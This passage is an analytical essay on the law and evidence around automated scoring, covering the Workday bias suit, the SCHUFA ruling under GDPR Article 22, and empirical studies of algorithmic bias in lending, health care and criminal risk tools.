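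On 6 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Such claims allege that a practice harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it to. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs revise them.

In June the judge allowed the revised claims to proceed. They are part of Mobley's case, although some news reports, including Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026), presented them as a California lawsuit. Workday had argued that California's law did not cover people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs replied that Workday designs and controls the tools at its California headquarters. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*,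 the judge called Workday's position "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries.

Plaintiffs in a separate California case accuse another vendor, Eightfold AI, of compiling reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent and ranking them by "likelihood of success".

None of the Workday rulings described here decides whether Workday's tools discriminated. An average applicant would be very unlikely to get a hundred rejections if every employer judged independently, but someone who kept applying for unsuitable jobs, or who met the same prejudice from many recruiters, could also be rejected that often. To tell these explanations apart, the court would need to know which employers had switched on the scoring, what scores Mobley and similar younger applicants received, and whether anyone opened his applications before rejecting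 them.

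## The SCHUFA ruling: when a score counts as the decision

Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions resembles one that the German credit agency SCHUFA made to the European Court of Justice (CJEU). The Court rejected it in December 2023, holding that a credit score can itself be the decision if lenders rely on it heavily enough, even though the lenders formally grant or refuse the loans.

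### What Article 22 restricts

The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Denying someone citizenship has a legal effect. Automatically refusing an online loan application has a similarly significant effect, but most targeted advertising does not.

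In practice this right is a ban, because it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may let software decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person must be able to have a human step in, give their own view and contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

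Much depends on the word "solely", which European regulators take to mean without meaningful human intervention, as Palmiotto explains. Signing whatever the program suggests does not count. An official needs the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the other relevant facts. Data protection authorities also look at staff training, reporting lines and chains of approval. The think tank FPF (2022) reviewed European cases and likewise concluded that a process can be solely automated despite some human involvement. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a human made the decision.

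### When software sorts and a person signs

If an official has real authority and reads the file, the decision normally falls outside Article 22, however much the software has already influenced the case. The GDPR's general rules still apply, so the organisation needs a legal basis for using the data. But the person loses the special safeguards for automated decisions, including the right to an explanation of the score.

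*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a reposted older article, notes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement and so appears to escape the ban in Article 22. It also predicted that the ban would see little use, like the 1995 rule it replaced. That forecast has not held up. The main example in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) is an 825 million euro fine for Uber over automated decisions.

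A Dutch court ruled in 2020 on SyRI, a system that combined government records to pick out people who might be committing benefit fraud. Campaigners argued that sending the authorities a risk report on someone was already a decision. The court agreed that a report affected the person significantly, but left open whether Article 22 applied, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). Instead, it considered this effect under the human right to private life and found that the law behind SyRI violated that right.

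### Five complications

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies five difficulties in applying Article 22 to decisions with several stages. The examples below are invented.

First, human review can be adequate overall but missing for some people. Suppose a bank clerk carefully reads 900 of 1,000 loan applications, while software rejects the 100 with the lowest scores without a human decision.

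It can also be unclear which step is the decision. In a talk announced by CIPIL (2020), a law centre at Cambridge, Binns described software that combines human judgements. If three interviewers each mark a candidate and a program rejects everyone whose average is below 6, the program makes the rejections even though people supplied all the judgements.

A third problem is whether Article 22 applies only when an effect actually occurs. For example, a bank's fraud filter might check transfers from 10,000 customers and freeze three of their accounts. If the possibility of a freeze is enough, the bank must provide the Article 22 safeguards to all 10,000 customers. If only actual effects count, it must provide them only to the three whose accounts were frozen, and they find out afterwards.

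Fourth, an early automated step can rule out options that a person might have chosen later. For example, an insurance agent might be allowed to take up to 10 per cent off a price set by software. The software estimates how much each customer is willing to pay, and quotes 900 euros to one and 600 to another with the same risk. Whatever the agent decides, the first customer will pay at least 810 euros and the second at most 600. Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, cites this kind of pricing as an example of automation that escapes Article 22 because a human makes the final decision.

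The last of the five complications is that focusing on the final step draws attention away from the earlier steps, which shape the choices of whoever decides at the end. Hildebrandt considers this perhaps the most important complication. It arises even when the software rules nothing out.

Suppose a housing officer has one flat and 60 applicants. Software estimates who will pay the rent on time and lists them in that order. The officer may choose anyone, but reads from the top and takes the first applicant who seems suitable. If each has a 30 per cent chance of seeming suitable, the applicant in place k gets the flat with a probability of

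0.7^(k − 1) × 0.3

The first applicant's chance of getting the flat was 30 per cent, the tenth's was 1.2 per cent and the twentieth's was 0.03 per cent. If the files had been in random order, each applicant would have had a chance of about 1.7 per cent. The officer applied the same standard to every file she opened and had full authority to choose differently. A regulator who examined only her work would find meaningful human involvement, even though the first applicant was about 25 times as likely to get the flat as the tenth.

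The software may also determine what the officer sees in each file. If a summary lists a missed rent payment but leaves out the hospital stay that caused it, she can weigh everything in front of her and still be misled. Someone would have to examine how the software ordered the cases and produced the summary to find the problem, because asking whether she exercised judgement would not reveal it.

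Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic cases. The SCHUFA case was already before the CJEU when Hildebrandt's review appeared in 2022.

### The refused loan

SCHUFA sells lenders information about how likely people are to meet their payments. It estimates this by comparing each person with others who have similar characteristics. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

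OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could be an automated decision.

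The CJEU worked through the three conditions in Article 22. It interpreted "decision" broadly to include calculating the probability that someone will be able to pay. This calculation was fully automated. Because the Court treated the score as the decision, it didn't have to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had read the application.

The remaining condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, did depend on how banks used the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it significantly affects the person and is itself a decision under Article 22.

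The Court rejected the reading that the score merely prepares a decision that the bank makes later. That reading has some appeal, because the bank signs the contract and can lend to someone with a low score, but it would have left OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the bank generally could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Companies could have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

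The ruling did not outlaw credit scores. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role, whether one of the exceptions applied and whether SCHUFA had met the other requirements. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about the German law that might have provided an exception, because it regulated how scores were used but not how they were calculated.

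### When the lender weighs other things too

The CJEU relied on the German court's description of what banks do, as Verfassungsblog (2023) noted. The CJEU set no numerical threshold for how strongly a lender must draw on a score before the score counts as the decision.

One bank might refuse 98 per cent of applicants with low scores and 10 per cent of those with high scores, while a second refuses 60 and 20 per cent. The first resembles the banks in the ruling. At the second, two in five people with low scores still get a loan because staff also consider income and savings. A low score at the second bank appears to raise the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, but part of that gap may exist because people with low scores also tend to earn less. If the gap is only 15 points among applicants with similar finances, the score affects decisions much less than it first appeared to.

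The same SCHUFA calculation could therefore count as a decision when it goes to the first bank but only as information when it goes to the second.

German courts disagreed about how to establish that a score had been decisive, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that it had been unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded the plaintiff 3,000 euros. The Leipzig court thought an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. Appeal courts in Munich and Nuremberg wanted specific evidence that the score had determined the particular refusal, since lenders must also consider factors such as income and collateral.

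Both approaches have a weakness. A customer can rarely produce the evidence the appeal courts wanted, because it is in the bank's files. A general presumption may be wrong for large loans, which staff examine more closely. Judges could ask lenders for refusal rates at different scores, which would show how much the score usually matters, but not whether it settled a particular customer's case.

The ruling's reach outside credit is also uncertain. The argument about divided information fits a case with a separate scoring company. An agency that calculates its own scores can explain both the score and its decision, so less would be lost if only the final step counted as the decision. Austria's highest administrative court nevertheless applied the ruling to the job seekers' scores. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner also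 drew conclusions for AI systems that prepare decisions.

The ruling is hardest to apply when software changes how closely someone looks at a case. In the Croydon figures, British visa officers granted nearly half of the visit applications rated red, too many to say that a red rating almost always led to refusal. But the rating did determine which applicants faced extra checks. A court would have to decide whether those checks were themselves a significant effect, as the Dutch judges thought a SyRI risk report was.

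Shortly before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer (2023) argued in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that "decision" should include recommendations and other steps that lead to a particular result. They also raised the main objection to their view, that the word "solely" seems to lose its purpose if a score counts as a decision even when a person makes the final choice. The Court's requirement of strong reliance partly answers this objection, because a score that lenders treat as one fact among many remains outside Article 22.

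Another Austrian dispute may clarify the limits. A consumer group challenged an online retailer's automated credit checks, and the CJEU was set to consider them, according to *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring set for EU top court review* (Westphal, 2025).

### What an explanation must contain

Treating a score as a decision helps the person scored only if they can find out how the software produced the score. The CJEU addressed this on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

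According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the Court required a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for the person to understand which of their data the software used and how. A complicated formula is not enough. One useful explanation would be how far a change in the data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed without one unpaid bill on record. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

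German customers were still disputing the same point in 2026. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) discussed the German case law shortly before the country's highest civil court was due to rule on four access claims against SCHUFA. The title means roughly "the principle of ineffectiveness", a play on the rule that EU rights must be effective in practice.

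In October 2026 Germany's top civil court ruled that SCHUFA cannot use trade secrecy as a blanket defence and must explain how it weighs each type of data. The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. The appeal court in Dresden must now hear the four cases again, so it is not yet settled how much detail the customers will get.

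### Sorting systems by what they do

Palmiotto objects to making protection depend on whether a decision is automated. On this view, SCHUFA was an easy case because the evidence showed that the banks left themselves little discretion. Most public systems assist officials who have some discretion, but these systems can still do serious harm. Palmiotto therefore proposes asking what the software's output is used for, and distinguishes three uses besides full automation.

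Automated triage sorts cases and directs them to staff. After Brexit, Britain set up a scheme for European residents who wanted to stay. It had received more than 7.2 million applications by the end of March 2023, and software assigned them to caseworkers based on their skills and experience. The main risk is unequal treatment, for instance if the software sends some groups' cases down a slower or stricter route.

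In cases about airline passenger data, the CJEU held that the criteria automated systems use to pick out people for investigation must be reliable, specific and non-discriminatory, and must take account of facts in a person's favour. It also required a human to examine each match before the authorities act against anyone. The Court set these limits without first asking whether the decision was automated.

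Automated evidence helps prove a fact. Canada withdrew refugee status from two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, after facial recognition software matched their photographs with those of Kenyan citizens. The sisters challenged the software, citing research that it misidentifies Black women more often. In Germany, a program uses recordings of asylum seekers to estimate the probability that they speak particular dialects, and adds the results to their files. People need to see such evidence and respond to it, whether or not an official makes the final decision.

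The taxonomy draws attention to rights that already exist outside data protection law. For the Dutch benefits model, for example, it would have raised the question of whether officials had reasonable grounds to suspect a family. But one system can have several uses, as Palmiotto acknowledges, and triage can affect results as much as suspicion does. Palmiotto developed the categories from migration cases, so they may need changes elsewhere. A court would also still have to determine how much the software influenced the outcome before choosing a remedy.

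### Britain loosens the rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with a more permissive rule. Organisations may generally let software make significant decisions alone if they tell the person affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

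The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A decision by an official who mostly follows a score could therefore count as solely automated. But the test concerns involvement in taking the decision, so it doesn't settle which step in the process counts as the decision. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement are meaningful. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

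### Changes in EU law

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would then state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also make the contract exception easier to use, because a lender could rely on it even if an employee could have made the same decision. The word "solely" would stay, so it would remain unclear how the article applies to decisions that software prepares and a person completes.

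Another part of the package could make explanations harder to get. It would let organisations refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the person was abusing the right of access. In February 2026 the EU's data protection bodies suggested reconsidering this lower standard of proof, according to Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler*.

The AI Act's duties, by contrast, apply even when a person makes the decision. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment, welfare and migration. It was due to apply to them from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the date to 2 December 2027. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, without having to prove that the software decided alone.

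Software that performs only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people. Most of the scores described so far do profile people, so they would not qualify. Meeting the oversight duty in Article 14 does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after SCHUFA, an organisation could give its staff everything Article 14 requires and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

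## When a score discriminates less than a person, and when more

Article 22 treats human involvement as a safeguard. Long before computers sorted applications, psychologists began testing the related belief that experts predict better than fixed rules. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gathered about 20 comparisons between trained experts and simple formulas, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did at least as well in almost all of them.

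A later meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), covered 136 comparisons. Formulas were clearly better in just under half, experts were clearly better in eight, and the two did about equally well in the rest. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview with the person.

These results concern accuracy, and a more accurate rule can still be worse for a minority. Suppose 900 applicants belong to a majority and 100 to a minority. An expert judges 70 per cent of each group correctly. A formula gets 80 per cent of the majority right but only 60 per cent of the minority, so its overall accuracy is

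0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 per cent

The formula outperforms the expert by 8 points, although minority applicants would have done better with the expert. The comparison also treats the recorded outcome as the truth, even when that outcome is a poor proxy, as arrests can be for crime.

### Why a rule might treat people more equally

A program gives the same score to any two files with the same entries, but two loan officers may judge them differently. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such unwanted variation "noise" and argues that algorithms can eliminate it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) summarise and dispute his argument in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. Noise alone doesn't favour either group, because random leniency and random harshness average out. But officers who can treat identical files differently can also act on prejudice. For example, an officer who finds a payslip missing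 can phone one applicant to ask for it and refuse another without asking.

Software also receives only the entries on a form, so its score can't depend on an applicant's face or accent, as a loan officer's decision might. This protects people less when the form includes a name or a postcode.

An organisation can also test a scoring rule on thousands of old cases before using it. Changing one of the rule's weights affects everyone at once, and is much faster than changing the habits of 300 officers.

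### Proving bias in a rule and in a person

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) bases a legal argument on the fact that software can be tested in this way. Suppose a manager turns down a woman, saying she lacked experience. The manager may be lying or may not know the real reason, and nobody can rerun the decision with a man who has the same record. With a program, an investigator can submit the same file again with one entry changed. The investigator can also look up which outcome the developers chose to predict, retrain the model on a different one and see who would have gained.

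Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that discrimination mostly enters when the people building the program choose the outcome it predicts, the inputs it uses and the past cases it learns from. They want the law to require organisations to keep the data and the code so that a court can examine those choices.

In an early example from the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places developed a program to sort them, trained on its staff's earlier choices. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. As Zuiderveen Borgesius explains, it reproduced the selectors' bias rather than adding a new one. The selectors had presumably been turning such applicants away for years, but their bias became much easier to demonstrate once it was part of a program.

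Such proof requires access to the scoring system, which SCHUFA long resisted giving and outsiders rarely get. Changing one entry also reveals little about racial discrimination when race is not an input. The investigator must then compare people from different groups who have the same true risk or need, which requires a reliable measure of that risk or need.

### Pandemic loans to Black-owned firms

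Lending provides some of the best evidence on what happens when software takes over part of a human process. In 2020 the United States set up the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent small businesses more than 800 billion dollars through private lenders. Each loan was a fixed percentage of the firm's payroll. The federal government guaranteed the loans in full, so lenders had no reason to avoid firms that might not repay. But many lenders received at least 100 times their usual number of applications and had to choose whom to serve first.

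Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, used these conditions to study race. They predicted each owner's race from name and location, which loan officers could usually see too. Black-owned firms received 26.5 per cent of the loans made by fintech lenders, the online firms with the most automated processing, compared with 6.2 per cent of those made by the four largest banks and 3.3 per cent of those made by small banks.

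Part of this difference arises because automation makes small loans worth processing and lets a lender serve areas where it has no branch, and Black-owned firms more often needed both. Howell and colleagues therefore followed some smaller banks that handed their processing to a software company partway through the programme. The share of these banks' loans going to Black-owned firms had been 4.4 per cent, and it rose by 6 percentage points relative to comparable banks that did not automate. The rise was still 4.3 points after adjustment for loan size, location and other characteristics of the firms, so smaller loans and wider reach explain less than a third of the effect.

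Another test used Lendio, a website that passed about 280,000 completed applications to lenders almost at random. At fintech lenders, Black-owned firms were as likely to get a loan as other similar firms. At conventional lenders they were 3.9 percentage points less likely, a relative gap of about 12 per cent. Applicants could not choose where Lendio sent them, so a preference for online lenders can't explain the difference. The banks' automation also helped Black-owned firms more in places with more racial hostility, which Howell and colleagues assessed using measures including racist Google searches, bias tests and housing segregation. This suggests that prejudice had contributed to the lending gap.

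The study is strong evidence for automating a clerical task. It is less informative about risk scores, because the software checked payrolls and documents rather than predicting who would repay. Snitkof, one of the five researchers, works for Ocrolus, a company that analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.

### Mortgages from people and from software

Lenders normally care about repayment, which makes discrimination harder to measure. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, reduced this difficulty by studying mortgages whose default risk the lender had passed on. Many American lenders sell their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that guarantee them. The companies set the guarantee fee from a table based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to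 the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the table pose the same credit risk to the lender, so risk should not explain a difference in their interest rates.

Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest than other borrowers with equivalent risk. In an earlier version of the study, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated the difference at 0.079 percentage points (7.9 basis points) on mortgages for buying a home, or about 158 dollars a year on a loan of 200,000 dollars. The published version estimates that such differences cost minority borrowers over 450 million dollars a year.

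Software did not eliminate racial gaps in loan prices. Fintech lenders had gaps similar to those of other lenders on loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They had smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), whose borrowers tend to have small deposits and lower credit scores. A pricing program can produce a racial gap without any information on race if, for example, it charges more to people who seem unlikely to compare offers.

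The evidence on approvals is weaker. The 2019 version estimated that lenders rejected between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015 because of discrimination, and it found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals. But Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, object that Bartlett and colleagues' estimates of the gap in denials did not account for applicants' credit scores and other key facts.

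Bhutta and colleagues used confidential data on mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019, when lenders denied about 18 per cent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. The data included credit scores, debts, deposits and the recommendation of government underwriting software, which is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood and which lenders can override. Among applicants who were similar in all four respects, Black people were still 2 percentage points more likely than white people to be turned down. A similar study of the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points.

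Even the 2 points may overstate discrimination. The most lenient lenders had almost no unexplained gap, as we would expect if stricter lenders were reacting to something missing from the data, such as an applicant's savings. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap was smaller at fintech lenders.

Most of the difference in denials therefore came from what was in the applicants' files. Black applicants' credit scores were over 40 points lower on average, and the race-blind software also recommended approval for them less often. A lender that always followed the software would remove its officers' prejudice from its decisions, along with any extra standards of its own that happened to exclude more minority applicants, but the gap in the software's recommendations would remain.

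Whether that remaining gap is unwarranted depends on how well credit records measure risk. Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) found that credit scores are less precise for groups that have had less access to credit. Someone who has paid rent on time for 20 years but never had a loan may have almost no credit record, so the software can only treat them like others with almost no record.

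### More accurate and less equal

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) found in *Predictably Unequal?* that better prediction can widen the gap between groups. They predicted defaults on American mortgages with traditional statistical models and with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, machine learning also increased the differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them.

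An invented example shows how this can happen without race as an input. A conventional model assigns 300 borrowers the same 10 per cent risk of default. A more flexible model takes account of how their incomes, debts and deposits combine, and splits them into 150 people with a risk of 6 per cent and 150 with a risk of 14 per cent. The safer half contains 120 of the 200 white borrowers and 30 of the 100 Black borrowers. The average predicted risks are now

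white borrowers: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 14 = 9.2 per cent

Black borrowers: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 14 = 11.6 per cent

Before the new model, everyone paid the same interest. With it, there is a gap of 2.4 points in average risk, which the lender will reflect in what it charges. Thirty Black borrowers gain from the new model and 70 lose.

Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the increase to this kind of flexibility and little of it to the model inferring people's race from other details. If the new predictions are right, the disparity is not unwarranted in the sense used here, because the model separates people whose risks differ. The model still makes credit more expensive for a group that already pays more. But Bhutta and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that better models could slightly reduce the gap in denials, since a lender may approve people it used to refuse and charge them a high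 rate.

A lender can also give a model goals other than accuracy. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* argues that combining machine learning with explicit fairness goals may help reduce disparities in access to credit. Someone then has to choose the goal and decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

In the best-known case of a biased score, the bias came from the choice of what to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program at a large American hospital. The program selected patients for a scheme that gave people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The data covered about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients.

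The program ranked patients by risk score and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the scheme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who received further information about them and considered whether they would benefit. The program prompted no such review for the rest.

The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. This understated how sick Black patients were, although cost seems a reasonable proxy for illness because sick people generally need expensive treatment. Black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be considerably sicker to qualify. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

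Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Doctors corrected only a little of the score's bias against Black patients. About 19 per cent of the patients who joined the scheme were Black. The figure would have been about 18 per cent if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and about 27 per cent if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score. They could therefore have corrected much more without changing the software, though they would have needed a good prediction of health.

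Changing what the model predicted had a much larger effect than the doctors did. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models on the same data. Black patients made up about 14 per cent of the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores when the model predicted cost, and about 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers then worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent.

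The case supports both sides of the argument about formal scoring. One poor choice by the developers disadvantaged Black patients wherever a hospital relied on the score. But researchers with access to the records could find the mistake, measure it and test a fix, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues had predicted. This would have been much harder with several hundred doctors' private impressions of who was sick.

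An ordinary audit might have missed the problem, because Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. The program therefore passed a common test of fairness for the outcome it predicted.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

That test, called calibration, requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. If 60 per cent of white people with a certain score go on to have the outcome, so should 60 per cent of Black people with that score. Another test requires equal error rates. In every group, the program must wrongly flag the same share of the people who don't go on to have the outcome and miss the same share of those who do.

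These tests gave conflicting results in a dispute over COMPAS, an American program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes how a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica started the dispute. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had flagged Black people at nearly twice the rate of white people. But it satisfied other criteria, including calibration.

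An invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows that both findings can be true. The base rate, the share of people who reoffend, is 40 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored high | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Scored low | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffend | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Scored high among those who don't reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
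| Scored low among those who reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since "high" means a 60 per cent chance and "low" a 20 per cent chance in both groups. Yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a high score as a harmless person in group B.

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derives the general rule. Let p be the base rate, v the share of high scorers who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags pN(1 − m). For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − v)/v wrongly. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the (1 − p)N harmless people gives

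false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For group A, the false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 = 0.33. If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the score never wrongly flags anyone.

A court could narrow the gap in errors by setting a higher threshold for group A. But it would then treat two people with the same risk differently because of their group, which the law usually forbids.

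A judge who sorts defendants into dangerous and harmless ones faces the same mathematical conflict that arises with software. Scoring only makes the conflict easy to see, so a formula can look less fair than a judge whose error rates nobody has calculated.

Whether a market looks fair can depend on which definition of fairness is used. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) applied six widely used definitions to American home loans and reached markedly different conclusions. When a lender or campaigner reports results for only one definition, readers should ask why they chose it.

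Neither test in the table settles whether a disparity is unwarranted. Error rates can differ between groups even when the program treats everyone with the same risk alike, as in the example. A score can also be equally calibrated across groups and still be seriously biased if the outcome it predicts is a bad proxy, as it was at the hospital. It usually makes sense to check whether the outcome is a good proxy before arguing about error rates.

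### Consistent bias and judgement that resists numbers

Solove and Matsumi think such comparisons between algorithms and people make the algorithms look better than they are. They argue that an algorithm can repeat a bias across an enormous number of cases, while human bias does less harm because it varies from person to person.

Variation between decision-makers helps people who can apply elsewhere, such as job applicants with many possible employers. A benefit claimant has only one agency and gets whichever officer is on duty. If 20 of its 100 officers reject everyone from a certain group and the other 80 are fair, a fifth of that group loses the benefit through bad luck. A biased score that wrongly rejects a fifth of the group does as much harm in total, and it may reject the same people every time they apply. But the agency can fix the score with one change, provided someone looks for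 the bias.

They also argue that results often cannot be both accurate and unbiased, because accurate data reflect a biased society. This is largely right about credit, where low scores can be a real effect of past discrimination. It did not hold at the hospital, where predicting illness instead of cost identified both sicker patients and more Black patients.

Solove and Matsumi's objection about values is harder to answer. A program gives more weight to things that can be counted, and some questions, such as how long a prison sentence should be, have no correct answer for it to predict. A defender of scoring can accept this and use scores only for questions of fact, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Solove and Matsumi doubt that people can keep questions of fact separate from questions of value, because a precise number draws attention away from everything else.

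### Fair scores in unfair systems

Narayanan objects to judging fairness at the level of the algorithm, arguing that a score's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, because officials, budgets and rules of appeal also affect the outcome. Several of the cases support this. In Kentucky, defendants with equal scores were treated less equally after judges received a uniform recommendation, and in Amsterdam, the reweighted model's bias reversed direction in live use.

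A defender can reply that researchers can measure the whole system, and some have. Howell and colleagues counted the loans that firms received, and the Allegheny County study that found a narrower racial gap counted actual investigations. The algorithm also affects the result, since the hospital's score largely determined who got extra help.

Narayanan also argues that the focus on discrimination draws attention away from other questions, such as whether a tool works. Vendors of hiring software advertise audits for bias but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never opened their products to independent tests of whether they predict job performance. When journalists tested one program that assessed applicants on video, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score considerably. Such a program could treat every group equally and still fail to predict job performance. But this is a reason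 for more testing, of human interviewers as well as software. Narayanan concedes that traditional interviews are not very effective either.

In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it had chosen using data on cost and efficiency. Reporters found that the share of Black residents living in these neighbourhoods was less than half the share of white residents. No test can determine how far a company must make up for the history behind such a map, and Narayanan considers this a matter for democratic politics. A defender of such rules can agree, and add that people could debate the disparity because the rule had produced a map, whereas many separate decisions by local managers might have had the same effect without anyone noticing.

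The threshold for detention can also be unjust, even if a score treats all groups alike. Narayanan cites a study by Stevenson and Mayson, who asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of certain crimes. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify even a short detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Making the scores fairer between groups would not help the people whom courts detain below that level. But Stevenson and Mayson could reach this conclusion only because the tools express risk as a number, which can be compared with the harm of jail in a way that a judge's impression of danger cannot.

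## What the sort leaves of the decision-maker's autonomy

A score can be fair to every group and still leave the official who receives it with little to decide. Officials have no general right to decide as they like, and the law limits judges' choices even without software. But legislatures and employers give some decisions to people so that someone will weigh the particulars of each case, and those being judged depend on that.

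### Options, reasons and pressure

Philosophers distinguish freedom, the ability to act without constraints, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires and values that move someone are independent and authentic (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*). In Joseph Raz's influential account, autonomy requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, as summarized in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000).

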